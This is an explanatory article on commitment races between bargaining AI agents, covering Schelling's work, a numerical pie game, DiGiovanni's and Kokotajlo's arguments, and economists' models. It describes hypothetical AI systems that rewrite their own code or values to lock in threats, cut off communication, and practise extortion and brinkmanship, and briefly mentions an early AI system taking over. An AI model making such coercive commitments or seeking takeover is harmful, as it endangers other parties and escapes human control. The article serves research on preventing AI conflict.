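# Commitment races between AI agents, and proposals to make agents more cautious about committing

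## Bargaining, threats and commitments between AI agents

In a commitment race, each of two bargaining agents gains by binding itself to a demand or a threat before it learns what the other has committed to. A commitment here is any binding restriction that an agent places on its own later behaviour, including a change to its values or its decision rule. The agent that commits first, and makes this known, leaves the other to choose between giving way and a damaging breakdown. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, the breakdown happens even though neither wanted it. The problem is familiar from strikes, tariff talks and nuclear deterrence. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up because AI agents (software systems that act with little supervision) may one day commit faster and more firmly than people can.

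### Why giving up options can help a bargainer

Bargaining has a broad meaning in this literature. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling applied the term to wage negotiations, the threat of massive retaliation and taking the right of way from a taxi. In each case, more for one side means less for the other, but both prefer a range of outcomes to no agreement. A demand is the share or terms a side insists on. The situation does not single out one demand as right. At any point in the range, at least one side would have conceded more to reach agreement, and the other side knows this, so each has to guess what the other expects of it.

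Schelling's answer was that a bargainer can settle the matter by giving up the freedom to retreat. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants it for $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher does little, since the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalled decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea in graduate school and then spent five years watching it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

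The bet helps only if the seller believes that it will hold. A commitment is credible when the other party has good reason to believe that its maker will carry it out. Schelling noted that the bet in his example is vulnerable because the seller can find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer.

Credibility matters even more for threats. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents does not want to strike, either before or after the employer answers. But it has a reason to bind itself to strike, because it never has to carry out a threat that works. Binding itself leaves the employer with what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage. By the same reasoning, any loophole that the other side can see weakens the threat, which is a problem for anyone who wants commitments to include an exit.

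In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each would most like the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then knows that only swerving himself will prevent the crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses the image of both drivers throwing out their steering wheels at the same moment to explain what might go wrong between advanced AI systems.

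Schelling had already worked through a slower version of that accident. He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. If a buyer and seller there bargain face to face, whoever first names a price with those words wins. If they bargain by letter, an offer binds when it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. A party whom no letter can reach has an advantage if the other side knows this, since no message can deter him from committing. Schelling added that the risk of both sides committing is itself a deterrent to committing. His account leaves open whether that deterrent is stronger than the incentive to commit first.

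### The pie game

A small numerical game makes the two pressures easier to compare. Two agents, A and B, divide a pie of size 1. Each either commits now to a demand of 0.8 or waits. If both wait, they split the pie evenly. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining 0.2. If both commit, their demands add up to 1.6, more than the whole pie. They then fight, and each ends up with −0.5, which is worse than not bargaining at all. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

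| | B waits | B commits to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| **A commits to 0.8** | 0.8, 0.2 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If A is sure that B will wait, A gets 0.8 by committing instead of 0.5 by waiting. If A knows that B has already committed, it does better to wait and get 0.2 than to commit too and get −0.5. B faces the same payoffs, so each agent wants to be the only one that commits. An agent that commits first and makes its commitment known can expect the other to give way.

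When A does not know whether B will commit, let *p* be the probability that it does. Committing gives A an average of 0.8(1 − *p*) − 0.5*p*, and waiting gives it 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*. The first is larger when *p* is below 0.3, so an agent that cares only about its own average payoff should commit if it thinks the other is less than 30% likely to commit, and wait if it thinks the chance is higher. If each agent commits with probability 0.3, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. They then fight in 9% of their encounters and get 0.41 each on average, less than the 0.5 each would get if both waited.

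The threshold depends on how much the agents lose in a clash. If a clash only wasted the pie and left both with 0, committing would be worthwhile up to *p* = 0.6. Heavier losses make a clear-headed agent more careful, but they also make a successful commitment more frightening to the other side. All of these figures are illustrative rather than measured, so conclusions that depend on their exact values deserve suspicion.

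### What could bind an AI agent

Whether AI agents will play anything like this game depends on how well they can bind themselves. Schelling found it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to make such commitments, and said that most of the ways they try are ambiguous or unsure. Several writers think that software could come closer to the "cross my heart" culture he imagined.

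Delegation is the most familiar way to commit. Schelling observed that a negotiator gains from instructions that are hard to change, so long as the other side can see them. An AI system could hand a negotiation to a subagent, a second AI process under its orders, with a written instruction to accept nothing below 0.8. Such an instruction is already easy to write, but for the commitment to work, the other side would also have to audit it and be satisfied that nobody will rewrite it and that no private instruction overrides it.

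In experiments, software has enforced commitments that both sides agree to. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents in a game of moving and trading negotiate contracts before anyone moves. They can agree on which tiles each will cover for the other, or one can offer the other up to 20 points for finishing. Software turns these agreements into structured contracts and enforces them. In another variant, the agreement stays in ordinary language and a judge interprets it when needed. In these experiments, the game provides the enforcement and both agents consent to it. An agent that wanted to bind itself to 0.8 over the other's objections would need another means of enforcement.

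A more drastic route is to change the agent itself. Kokotajlo argued that devastating commitments will be far more available to artificial general intelligence (AI with at least the general abilities of a person), because such a system could "just alter the code". A human cannot develop a lifelong resolve for revenge at will. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives milder examples. An AI might undergo fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to acquire an added goal that others would then target with their threats. It might also leave its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or rule for choosing between acts. DiGiovanni suggests that the other side could verify such changes with interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings.

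The last route is for each agent to bind itself to a program, a bargaining procedure that the other agent can read and that can take the other's program as input. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces the idea to Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that programs that read each other can reach full cooperation in games played only once. The early constructions relied on exact matching of code, so two programs that behaved alike but differed in a single character would not match. Andrew Critch later replaced the matching with proofs about the other program's behaviour that an agent with limited computing power can carry out. In early experiments, language models playing games in which players can see each other's code both cooperated and deceived.

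Of these routes, written instructions and software-enforced contracts are available now, and mutually readable programs have been studied mathematically and in small experiments. Self-modification that a rival can verify and successors whose policy a rival can trust to stay fixed are conjectures about future systems. DiGiovanni writes of capabilities that AIs "might develop". *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that schemes of this type would require agents to reveal their strategies or the source code of their models, which their owners may refuse to allow.

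Still, such capabilities are useful, which is a reason to expect somebody to build them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that becomes more trustworthy by credibly committing to erase any private information it receives. The paper also calls the ability to commit "dual-use", because a system that has it can make reliable threats as well as promises, and lists extortion and brinkmanship among the results.

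### Conditional commitments and updateless agents

The commitment in the pie game is crude because it fixes a demand of 0.8 whatever the other agent does. A conditional commitment depends on what the other agent has committed to. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* explains that mutual cooperation becomes stable if each player commits to cooperate on condition that the other makes the matching commitment. A player who withdraws the commitment also loses the other's cooperation.

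Conditional commitments can still be aggressive. DiGiovanni describes an agent, Alice, who follows a program. If she can prove that the other agent, Bob, would eventually accept her demands if she stuck to them, she demands everything. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Against a Bob who always gives way, Alice gets everything. Two copies of her program would settle on half each, since neither can prove that the other would accept less. If Bob has locked in a demand of 0.8, Alice fights. Her program therefore avoids some of the clashes in the table but not others, depending on whom she meets.

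Some agents might behave as if committed without taking a separate step to commit. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information, even where that information now favours another act. When A learns in the pie game that B has committed to 0.8, an ordinary agent in A's position compares 0.2 with −0.5 and gives way. An updateless A instead follows the policy it would have chosen before the news. If it thought then that agents like B usually predict how A will respond, and commit only against those who give way, a policy of refusing would have looked good, because it would usually have kept B from committing and left each with 0.5. So A refuses even in the unlucky case where B has committed anyway, and both get −0.5.

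How sensible this is depends on what A believed beforehand. Suppose a policy of giving way always gets A 0.2, while refusing gets A 0.5 if B predicts it and −0.5 if B does not. Refusing then looks better only if A thinks B is more than 70% likely to predict it. An agent that fixed its policy based on a poor early guess about that probability would keep following the policy even after it had a better estimate.

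Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once. Some decision theorists hold that an updateless agent doesn't need commitments in the usual sense, because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni sets that dispute aside and counts resolving to decide updatelessly as a commitment. This seems the right choice for studying commitment races, because the other party faces the same refusal whether or not we call it a commitment.

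### A phase before the bargaining

The pie game involves only one decision, while DiGiovanni's model unfolds over time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, published the model in June 2026. It starts from the theory of mutually readable programs but drops several of that theory's assumptions, including the assumption that agents choose their programs simultaneously.

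The model has two phases, separated by a time *T*, the first moment at which each agent knows the single program to which the other has committed. *T* comes when the agents have chosen their programs and verified each other's, so it need not be a deadline set from outside. The agents bargain after *T*. Each agent's program determines what it demands and what it will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict, and the agents credibly report both to each other. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If the demands are incompatible, as when one agent has committed to demanding 50% and the other 70%, each agent does what it said it would do.

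Most of the strategy lies before *T*. At any moment in this earlier phase an agent can do one of three things:

- It can commit to some constraint on the program it will use. The constraint may be partial, such as never accepting less than half, and leave the rest for later.
- It can open or close an information channel, for instance a server that both sides trust, through which it would learn what the other has committed to.
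- It can prepare, by thinking longer about strategy or by developing better ways to commit.

An agent can benefit from cutting off communication, like Schelling's bargainer whom no letter can reach. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but cannot yet commit to it credibly. Bob might lock in a high demand in the meantime, but he would want to only if he expected it to influence her. Alice can show him that it will not by cutting herself off until she is ready. DiGiovanni notes the danger that Bob may do the same.

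In these terms, an agent that commits in the pie game fixes its whole program at the first opportunity, while an agent that waits is still preparing or listening. These are the two ends of a range, and an agent in between might rule out a few terrible bargains early but leave its demand open. The model alone does not explain why an agent would fix too much too soon, before it has learned what it could.

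DiGiovanni lists simplifications in the model and calls them non-trivial. Agents make only fully credible commitments and neither has private information, so the model leaves out bluffing and honest disbelief. Schelling thought disbelief was a fine defence against threats until it fails to impress the other side, at which point both lose. DiGiovanni expects, but has not shown, that adding these things would leave the main lessons unchanged for the most promising remedies, such as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off. The model also has only two agents interact at a time, which removes most of the role of reputation. The effect of this omission is unclear, because a reputation for firmness makes threats believable but a reputation for bullying invites retaliation.

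A reader commenting on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* questions whether incompatible demands have to end in disaster. The reader imagines two agents who each insist on 51% and punish any shortfall by destroying a proportional part of the other's share. Under the rule the reader proposes, both finish with 47%. The −0.5 in the pie game represents a much harsher clash. There is less reason to worry about commitment races to the extent that agents choose graded punishments of this kind.

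DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither agent could do better by changing only its own. In the pie game, the outcomes in which exactly one agent commits are equilibria, and a theory that assumed equilibrium would never predict that both are certain to commit. Agents that have not yet learned about each other may have badly mistaken beliefs, and the model allows them to make incompatible commitments. The model leaves out human developers' choices, such as whether to train their systems to be cooperative. Proposals to make AI agents more cautious about committing concern those choices, so their effects have to be added to the model as a change in how the agents behave before *T*.

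## The case that AI agents will commit too early

An agent would have little to fear from a commitment race if it could wait, learn what the other side had committed to, and then choose well. The worry is that waiting puts an agent at a disadvantage, even though both agents would be safer if both waited. *The Commitment Races problem* argued this in 2019 about one particular type of agent. DiGiovanni has since raised a similar worry without assuming that type. Economists have modelled the same problem since 1982, and their results depend heavily on how commitments can fail.

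### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo used "consequentialist" to mean an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions, regardless of how its options came about. If a rival has maliciously removed its better options, it picks the best of those that remain and does not hold the malice against the rival. This definition excludes most people, who will often accept a loss to avoid rewarding a cheat.

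Such an agent, in his view, is both a bully and a coward. It will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and it will give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would leave it worse off. In the pie game, even if the two agents are equally strong and clever, the one that commits first acts as the bully and gets the larger share, while the other acts as the coward.

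Concern for reputation usually restrains this behaviour. Even a consequentialist schoolchild would refuse to hand over lunch money if doing so invited more bullying later. Kokotajlo expects this restraint to fail when the stakes of a single encounter are very high, or when few others will hear of it. He also doesn't think that repeated dealings guarantee fair terms. He cites the folk theorem, which implies that patient players in a repeated game can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones, by threatening to punish anyone who deviates.

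He counts an agent as committing first if the other agent learns of the commitment before making its own choice, even if the commitment itself comes later. Each agent learns about the other as it thinks, makes choices along the way, and gives way to any commitments it has learned about by then. Suppose A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without having heard of it. Neither was first in this sense, and they clash. Now suppose that on Monday, before choosing anything, A works out that B will commit on Tuesday whatever A does. A gives way, so B has in effect gone first although it acted later. Being good at predicting the other side can therefore be a handicap, at least for an agent that always adapts to what it predicts.

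Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is stronger in acausal bargaining, where agents have no contact and adjust to one another by predicting what the others will do. Because other agents are in effect observing its reasoning, an agent cannot bluff, and it always has an incentive to commit before thinking further. How much this matters depends on whether such bargaining ever happens, which he left open.

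### Why each commits sooner than both would like

In the pie game, A does better by committing than by waiting if *p*, the chance that B commits, is below 0.3. On average, A gains 0.3 − *p* by committing instead of waiting.

A's choice also affects B. When A commits, B loses 0.3 if it was waiting and 1.3 if it had also committed, for an average loss of 0.3 + *p*. A itself gains an average of 0.3 − *p*, so its commitment lowers the pair's combined payoff by an average of 2*p*. At best, committing moves 0.3 from B to A, and any chance that B has also committed makes the pair worse off on average. An agent that counts only its own payoff will still commit whenever *p* is below 0.3, and in this sense agents in the game commit too readily. When each commits with probability 0.3, their combined payoff averages 0.18 less than if both had waited.

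That figure assumes that each agent has judged the other correctly. If each instead puts the chance that the other will commit at 20%, each expects 0.54 from committing and 0.44 from waiting, so both commit and they fight every time. Underestimating that chance by ten percentage points has raised the rate of conflict from 9% to 100%. The jump is so abrupt because all the agents in the example reason identically and switch at the same threshold. In a varied population the rate would rise more gradually, but agents who underestimated each other's readiness to commit would still fight more often.

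Kokotajlo responds to the objection that intelligent agents would foresee the bad outcome and choose a better commitment. He agrees that an agent has a reason to learn and think more before doing anything drastic, but argues that it also has a reason to act before others have finished learning about it, because only then can its commitment influence them. He expects this to push agents into committing much sooner than they otherwise would, when they may be less wise than the humans who can already see the danger.

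He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot of money grows each time one of them passes. On any turn, a player can take the larger part of the pot and end the game. Both would gain from passing for a long time, but a player who expects the other to take the money next turn does better to take it now. The same reasoning applies to the turn before, and so on back to the start, so the first player ends the game at once. Similarly, agents deciding how long to think before they commit would gain as a group from being patient, but each has a reason to commit sooner.

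*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives a further reason not to rely on intelligence: an early AI system might become powerful without becoming good at avoiding bargaining failures, since it might not need that skill to take over. There may also be no single rational way to act in a given encounter. Two very capable agents can start from different prior beliefs, or take different shortcuts where full calculation is impossible, and so make incompatible demands.

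Another objection is that an AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other silly arguments for haste, and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it. The pie game gives his caution some support, because when *p* is below 0.3, committing is the better choice for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. The argument for haste is therefore not simply a mistake that a cleverer agent would avoid.

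He did not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome. He described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", but added in September 2020 that he considered the problem among the most important to think about.

### Why software may be more exposed than people

People often want to make commitments they will regret, and much of their protection comes from being bad at committing. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society today, but this may not carry over to AI systems that are better at binding themselves. Kokotajlo makes this case partly with anecdotes. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been physically able to bind herself to any threat she liked. Kokotajlo himself resolved to be updateless a few years before writing, soon after he learned of the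 idea, and was later glad that he had been unable to make the resolution stick.

An AI system that can rewrite its own code would lack that protection. It might also convince others more easily that a commitment is real, especially if they can predict its behaviour in detail. Kokotajlo adds that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than any human bully, which would remove another deterrent. He doesn't find the human record very reassuring either, because people do make brutal threats and get into ruinous fights, particularly where there is no authority above them. He wants AI systems to be less prone to this than people are.

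His point about reputation is more debatable. He suggests that reputation may restrain AI systems less than people, because a sufficiently devastating threat outweighs any concern about later dealings, and because an AI may not believe it lives among powerful agents who would exploit weakness. That could be true of two systems that meet only once, with very high stakes. It is less plausible for a commercial system whose thousands of counterparties can compare records. Such a system would have more at stake in its reputation than most people do, though it might want a reputation for never backing down.

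### Looking first and backing down

Kokotajlo's consequentialists are an extreme type, and his argument does not fully spell out some of its steps. DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) is an attempt to fill them in. He supposes that two agents, Alice and Bob, can make fully credible conditional commitments, can overcome any problem of private information, and bargain through programs that can respond to each other. He then asks why their demands might still be incompatible, and examines the obvious ways Bob might try to prevent this.

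Alice has registered her program on a server that both trust, so Bob could look up what it will demand before he commits, then choose a program that fits. But Alice can anticipate this. If Bob looked, he probably did so to adapt to her demands, which makes him likely to concede to them. So she has a reason to add a clause to her program that demands more if Bob consulted the server before locking in his own program. If she cannot write such a clause, she can watch the server and commit to a high demand as soon as Bob has consulted it. Either way, Bob avoids a conflict by looking but probably gets a worse deal.

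Suppose that in the pie game, Bob thinks Alice is one of two types. One type demands 0.5 if Bob has not looked and 0.8 if he has. The other always demands 0.8. The table gives Bob's payoff in each case.

| | Alice demands more only if Bob looked | Alice always demands 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob looks, then takes what is left** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Bob does not look and demands 0.5** | 0.5 | −0.5 |

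If Bob is 80% confident that Alice is the type that punishes looking, demanding 0.5 without looking gives him 0.3 on average, compared with 0.2 for looking. He will therefore choose not to look and accept a one-in-five chance of a fight. Below 70% confidence, he does better to look. In DiGiovanni's account, the choice likewise depends on Bob's values, his risk tolerance and how likely he thinks he is to win a conflict.

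Bob could instead commit, without looking, to a program that backs down. It would start with some demand, check whether that demand clashes with Alice's, and lower it if so. This seems to let him benefit from committing early without the danger, but it gives Alice a reason to demand more, because her program can take Bob's as input. She could add a clause that raises her demand if Bob's program lowers its demands when they clash. If Bob expects this, he may prefer a program that does not back down, and he then faces the same odds as in the table.

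The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements applies the same reasoning to a commitment with an exit. An agent might commit to demanding 60% of a resource unless it verifies that the other agent has made an incompatible commitment. But it might make the commitment unconditional instead, out of concern that the other agent would see the exit and demand more in response.

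DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents will reason so similarly that they settle on matching demands without communicating. He explains how agents with very good tools for avoiding miscoordination can still miscoordinate, but he rejects the claim that miscoordination, or even risking it, is inevitable or rational.

The explanation also depends on what Alice can detect. If Bob could read her program in secret, he would adapt to it without being penalized. In the pie game, looking secretly and then making the best reply gets him 0.8 if she has not committed and 0.2 if she has, which is better than committing or waiting blindly. He cannot do this if a server logs every visit. But where espionage or shrewd guesswork is possible, an honest Bob cannot easily prove that he did not look. Alice may then demand more from him anyway, and he will have gained nothing by giving up the information.

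DiGiovanni noticed that his argument resembles a commitment race. He finds the phrase helpful in some contexts, but thinks it carries associations his argument doesn't need, and he knew of no public writing that had spelled the argument out precisely. More broadly, he objects when people say that Bob refuses to look because he "doesn't want to be exploited" or wants to avoid "moving second", and then draw conclusions from the metaphor. Someone might conclude, for example, that Bob should ignore every offer to limit the damage of a conflict, since responding to an offer is a way of moving second. DiGiovanni disagrees, because Bob has a reason to avoid a particular piece of information only if he expects the other side to treat him worse for having it.

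### Closed channels and slow verification

An agent that fears the penalty for looking can make itself unable to look, as Alice does in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* when she cuts herself off until she is ready to commit. If both agents do this, they are back in the original pie game, where each must guess what the other will do, and neither will receive the warning that would have led it to hold back. An agent that has cut itself off also will not learn if the other has adopted a program that would accept an even split.

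Agents can also commit to incompatible demands because checking a commitment takes time. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs, each able to lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Neither can immediately verify that the other has locked in its demand, so both may lock in 60% during the delay and discover only afterwards that their demands total 120%.

Committing to demand 60% is a worse gamble than committing to demand 80% if a clash is just as destructive, even though 60% sounds much milder. With the payoffs of the pie game, a successful commitment to 0.6 gains only 0.1 over an even split. If the other agent has also committed, the agent gets −0.5 instead of the 0.4 it could have had by giving way, a loss of 0.9. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a clash is below 10%.

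Whether the chance is that low depends on how long verification takes. Suppose each AI has a 1% chance of locking in its demand on any given day, and verification takes two days. If A locks in today, it will clash with B if B locked in during the last two days, which A can't yet see, or locks in during the next two, before B can see A's commitment. The chance of this is about 4%, so A should commit. If verification takes fifteen days, the chance rises to about 26%, and A should not. Faster verification makes any one commitment less likely to end in conflict, but it also gives each side more reason to commit first. The calculation depends on the accuracy of A's estimate of how likely B is to commit, and B may be making the same estimate about A and deciding to act today.

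### When each side insists on what it thinks is fair

The agents in these examples try to get more than an even share, but those in Kokotajlo's most worrying example want only to avoid being bullied. Two artificial general intelligences think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

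The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are well-known rules for dividing gains fairly. The Nash solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When two agents divide a pie and each values every slice equally, both rules give each agent half. The rules can produce different divisions when one agent values each additional slice less than the last.

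Suppose the first agent's gain is the square root of its share of a resource, so a quarter of the resource is worth half as much to it as the whole. The second agent's gain is its share. If *x* is the first agent's gain and *y* the second's, the best available combinations lie on the curve *y* = 1 − *x*². If the agents fail to agree, both get 0.

- The Nash solution maximises *x*(1 − *x*²). The slope of this expression is zero when 3*x*² = 1, which gives gains of 0.577 and 0.667. In terms of the resource, the first agent gets 33.3% and the second 66.7%.
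- Each agent could at most gain 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes the two gains equal. Solving *x* = 1 − *x*² gives 0.618 for both. The first agent now gets 38.2% of the resource and the second 61.8%.

The first agent does better under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second does better under Nash. If each insists on the rule that favours it, they demand gains of 0.618 and 0.667 respectively, which no division can provide because together they would need 104.9% of the resource. Each can sincerely say that it is asking only for its fair share, and each sees the other's demand as an attempt to bully it.

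The two agents would be fighting over less than 5% of the resource. For the first agent, insisting raises its gain from 0.577 to 0.618 if the other gives way and reduces it to nothing if the other does not. Insisting is therefore worthwhile only if the other is at least 93% likely to give way, and the threshold for the second agent is about the same. So two consequentialists who met without prior commitments would be unlikely to fight over this. The danger in Kokotajlo's story arises because each agent committed to a definition of bullying, and to punishing it heavily, long before it knew that anyone held a different definition.

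The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* raises the possibility that separately developed systems will end up with mismatched bargaining rules without anyone intending it, whether or not their developers chose those rules explicitly. Its example is a version of the game "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Stravinsky gives the greatest total benefit, while Bach shares the benefit more equally. A system that maximises the total and a system that favours equality would go to different concerts, although both rules are reasonable.

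### What economists have found about simultaneous commitments

Schelling argued informally that two rational bargainers could both commit and so fail to agree. In 1982, the economist Vincent Crawford formalised this argument. In his model, two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and what share to demand. If the demands clash, each can back down at a cost. Each bargainer learns its own cost only after making its demand, and never learns the other's. The talks fail if neither backs down. According to the summary of Crawford's result in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011), equilibria without failure typically exist when high costs of backing down are likely, but every equilibrium carries some risk of failure when high costs are unlikely enough.

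Dutta's simplified version of the model helps explain why weak commitments make some failure unavoidable. The pie has size 1, and both sides get 0 if talks fail. With probability *q*, the penalty for backing down is larger than the whole pie, so a bargainer is stuck with its demand. Otherwise, it can back down without penalty. If both back down, they split the difference.

If *q* = 0.3 and both bargainers plan to demand 0.5, one of them can do better on average by demanding 0.65. In 9% of cases both are stuck and the greedier bargainer gets nothing. In 21% only the greedier bargainer is stuck, and it gets 0.65. In another 21% only the other is stuck, and the greedier bargainer gets 0.5. In the remaining 49% both back down and it gets 0.575. Its average is about 0.523, which is more than the 0.5 it would get from an even split, so the risk that both are stuck is worth taking and the even split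 is not an equilibrium. Dutta proves that every equilibrium involves some risk of failure whenever *q* is above zero and below one half.

Every value of *q* between 0 and 1 also has an equilibrium in which both sides demand (1 + *q*)/2 and talks fail whenever both are stuck. The table shows what this implies.

| Chance that each side is stuck | Each side demands | Talks fail | Average payoff for each |
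|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1% | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 9% | 0.455 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 36% | 0.320 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 81% | 0.095 |

The lower rows matter most for AI agents, because the concern is that software will be able to bind itself reliably. In this model, strong commitments make peaceful agreement possible, but they also make the bad equilibrium far worse. Which outcome occurs depends on what the agents expect of each other.

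In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reach a bleaker conclusion by adding a small cost to making a commitment. The cost mainly discourages modest commitments. Suppose B has committed to half the pie. A can pay the cost to commit to the other half, or wait and get that half without paying. A therefore waits, which leaves B no reason to commit to only half.

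Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly rule out any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and look at which outcomes survive. If commitment attempts never fail, three outcomes survive. In two of them one side gets everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts succeed only with some probability *q* below 1, a single outcome survives, and it involves conflict with probability *q*². At *q* = 0.9 that is 81%, as in the last row of the table, but here no peaceful outcome survives. The results are similar when commitments are free, with a slightly weaker test for ruling out strategies.

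Dutta thinks this model predicts disagreement "all too readily". In it, a bargainer whose commitment attempt fails has to back down whatever the other side does. He objects that a bargainer that is free to choose would stand firm if it saw the other giving way. Both sides in the model also demand as much as possible, which they can risk partly because a failed negotiation only wastes the pie. A bargainer that faces a demand for everything gets nothing whether it fights or gives way. If fighting left it with −0.5, as in the pie game, it would have more reason to hold back.

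Dutta's own results are more hopeful. In his model, the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to stand firm. If both face the same cost, disagreement does not occur in equilibrium. A greedier demand is less likely to succeed because it leaves less for the other side, which makes conceding harder. When the costs are independent, disagreement is also absent provided high costs are likely enough. In his later model, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. These models fit agents that know a good deal about each other's situation. They are a poor fit for the agents DiGiovanni describes, who deliberately avoid learning about each other.

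Commitments in ordinary negotiations are usually much weaker than these. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur gives the example of the 2015 Greek debt talks. In May, the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, assured the public that his government would not back down on pensions and labour issues, but in July he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of his red lines. In Tatur's model, an attempted commitment has only a small probability of binding. The two sides begin with slightly incompatible proposals and then nearly always compromise. As the probability of binding shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. Human bargaining may look fairly safe partly because human commitments are so often this weak.

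The harm from incompatible commitments also depends on how long they last. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), both sides begin with incompatible commitments, but these wear off at random, and the sides reach agreement once one commitment has worn off. The result is delay instead of permanent conflict. An AI agent that had altered its own values could not count on the change wearing off.

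People given truly binding commitments have coped better than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. A proposer suggested a division, and a responder set a minimum acceptable amount. In one version of the game, both could first make an irrevocable commitment at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. If their commitments clashed, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing. Theory predicted that proposers would not commit and that responders would claim nearly everything. Instead, both committed to roughly half. In late rounds, these pairs wasted almost no money, whereas pairs who could not commit still lost money through rejected offers.

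Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern. Both motives involve caring about how a situation came about, which Kokotajlo's consequentialists do not. An even split was also an obvious point of agreement for people dividing a few euros. Two AI systems with different values may have no such point when they are dividing something that each measures differently.

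## The case that capable agents will avoid such conflicts

Several writers expect advanced AI agents to do at least as well as the people in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, since an agent clever enough to foresee a commitment race might also be clever enough to stay out of it. Some people who study the problem agree. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni writes that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects to the specific arguments people give for this as overconfident.

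### Refusing to reward whoever commits first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk and decision theory, replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. A responder who cares only about its own money will accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who knows this can keep nearly everything.

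Suppose there is $10 to divide and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the responder accepts an unfair division just rarely enough that the proposer does not gain by proposing it. If the proposer wants to keep $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer gets just under $5 on average. More generally, the responder accepts a proposal that leaves the proposer *x* dollars with a probability just under 5/*x*. The table shows the limiting values.

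| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

Committing earlier doesn't help the proposer, because a commitment to keep $6 faces the same odds as a simple proposal to keep $6. (Yudkowsky told the story with the roles reversed. A responder threatens to refuse anything below $6, and he, as the proposer, offers $6 slightly less than five times in six. The arithmetic is the same.)

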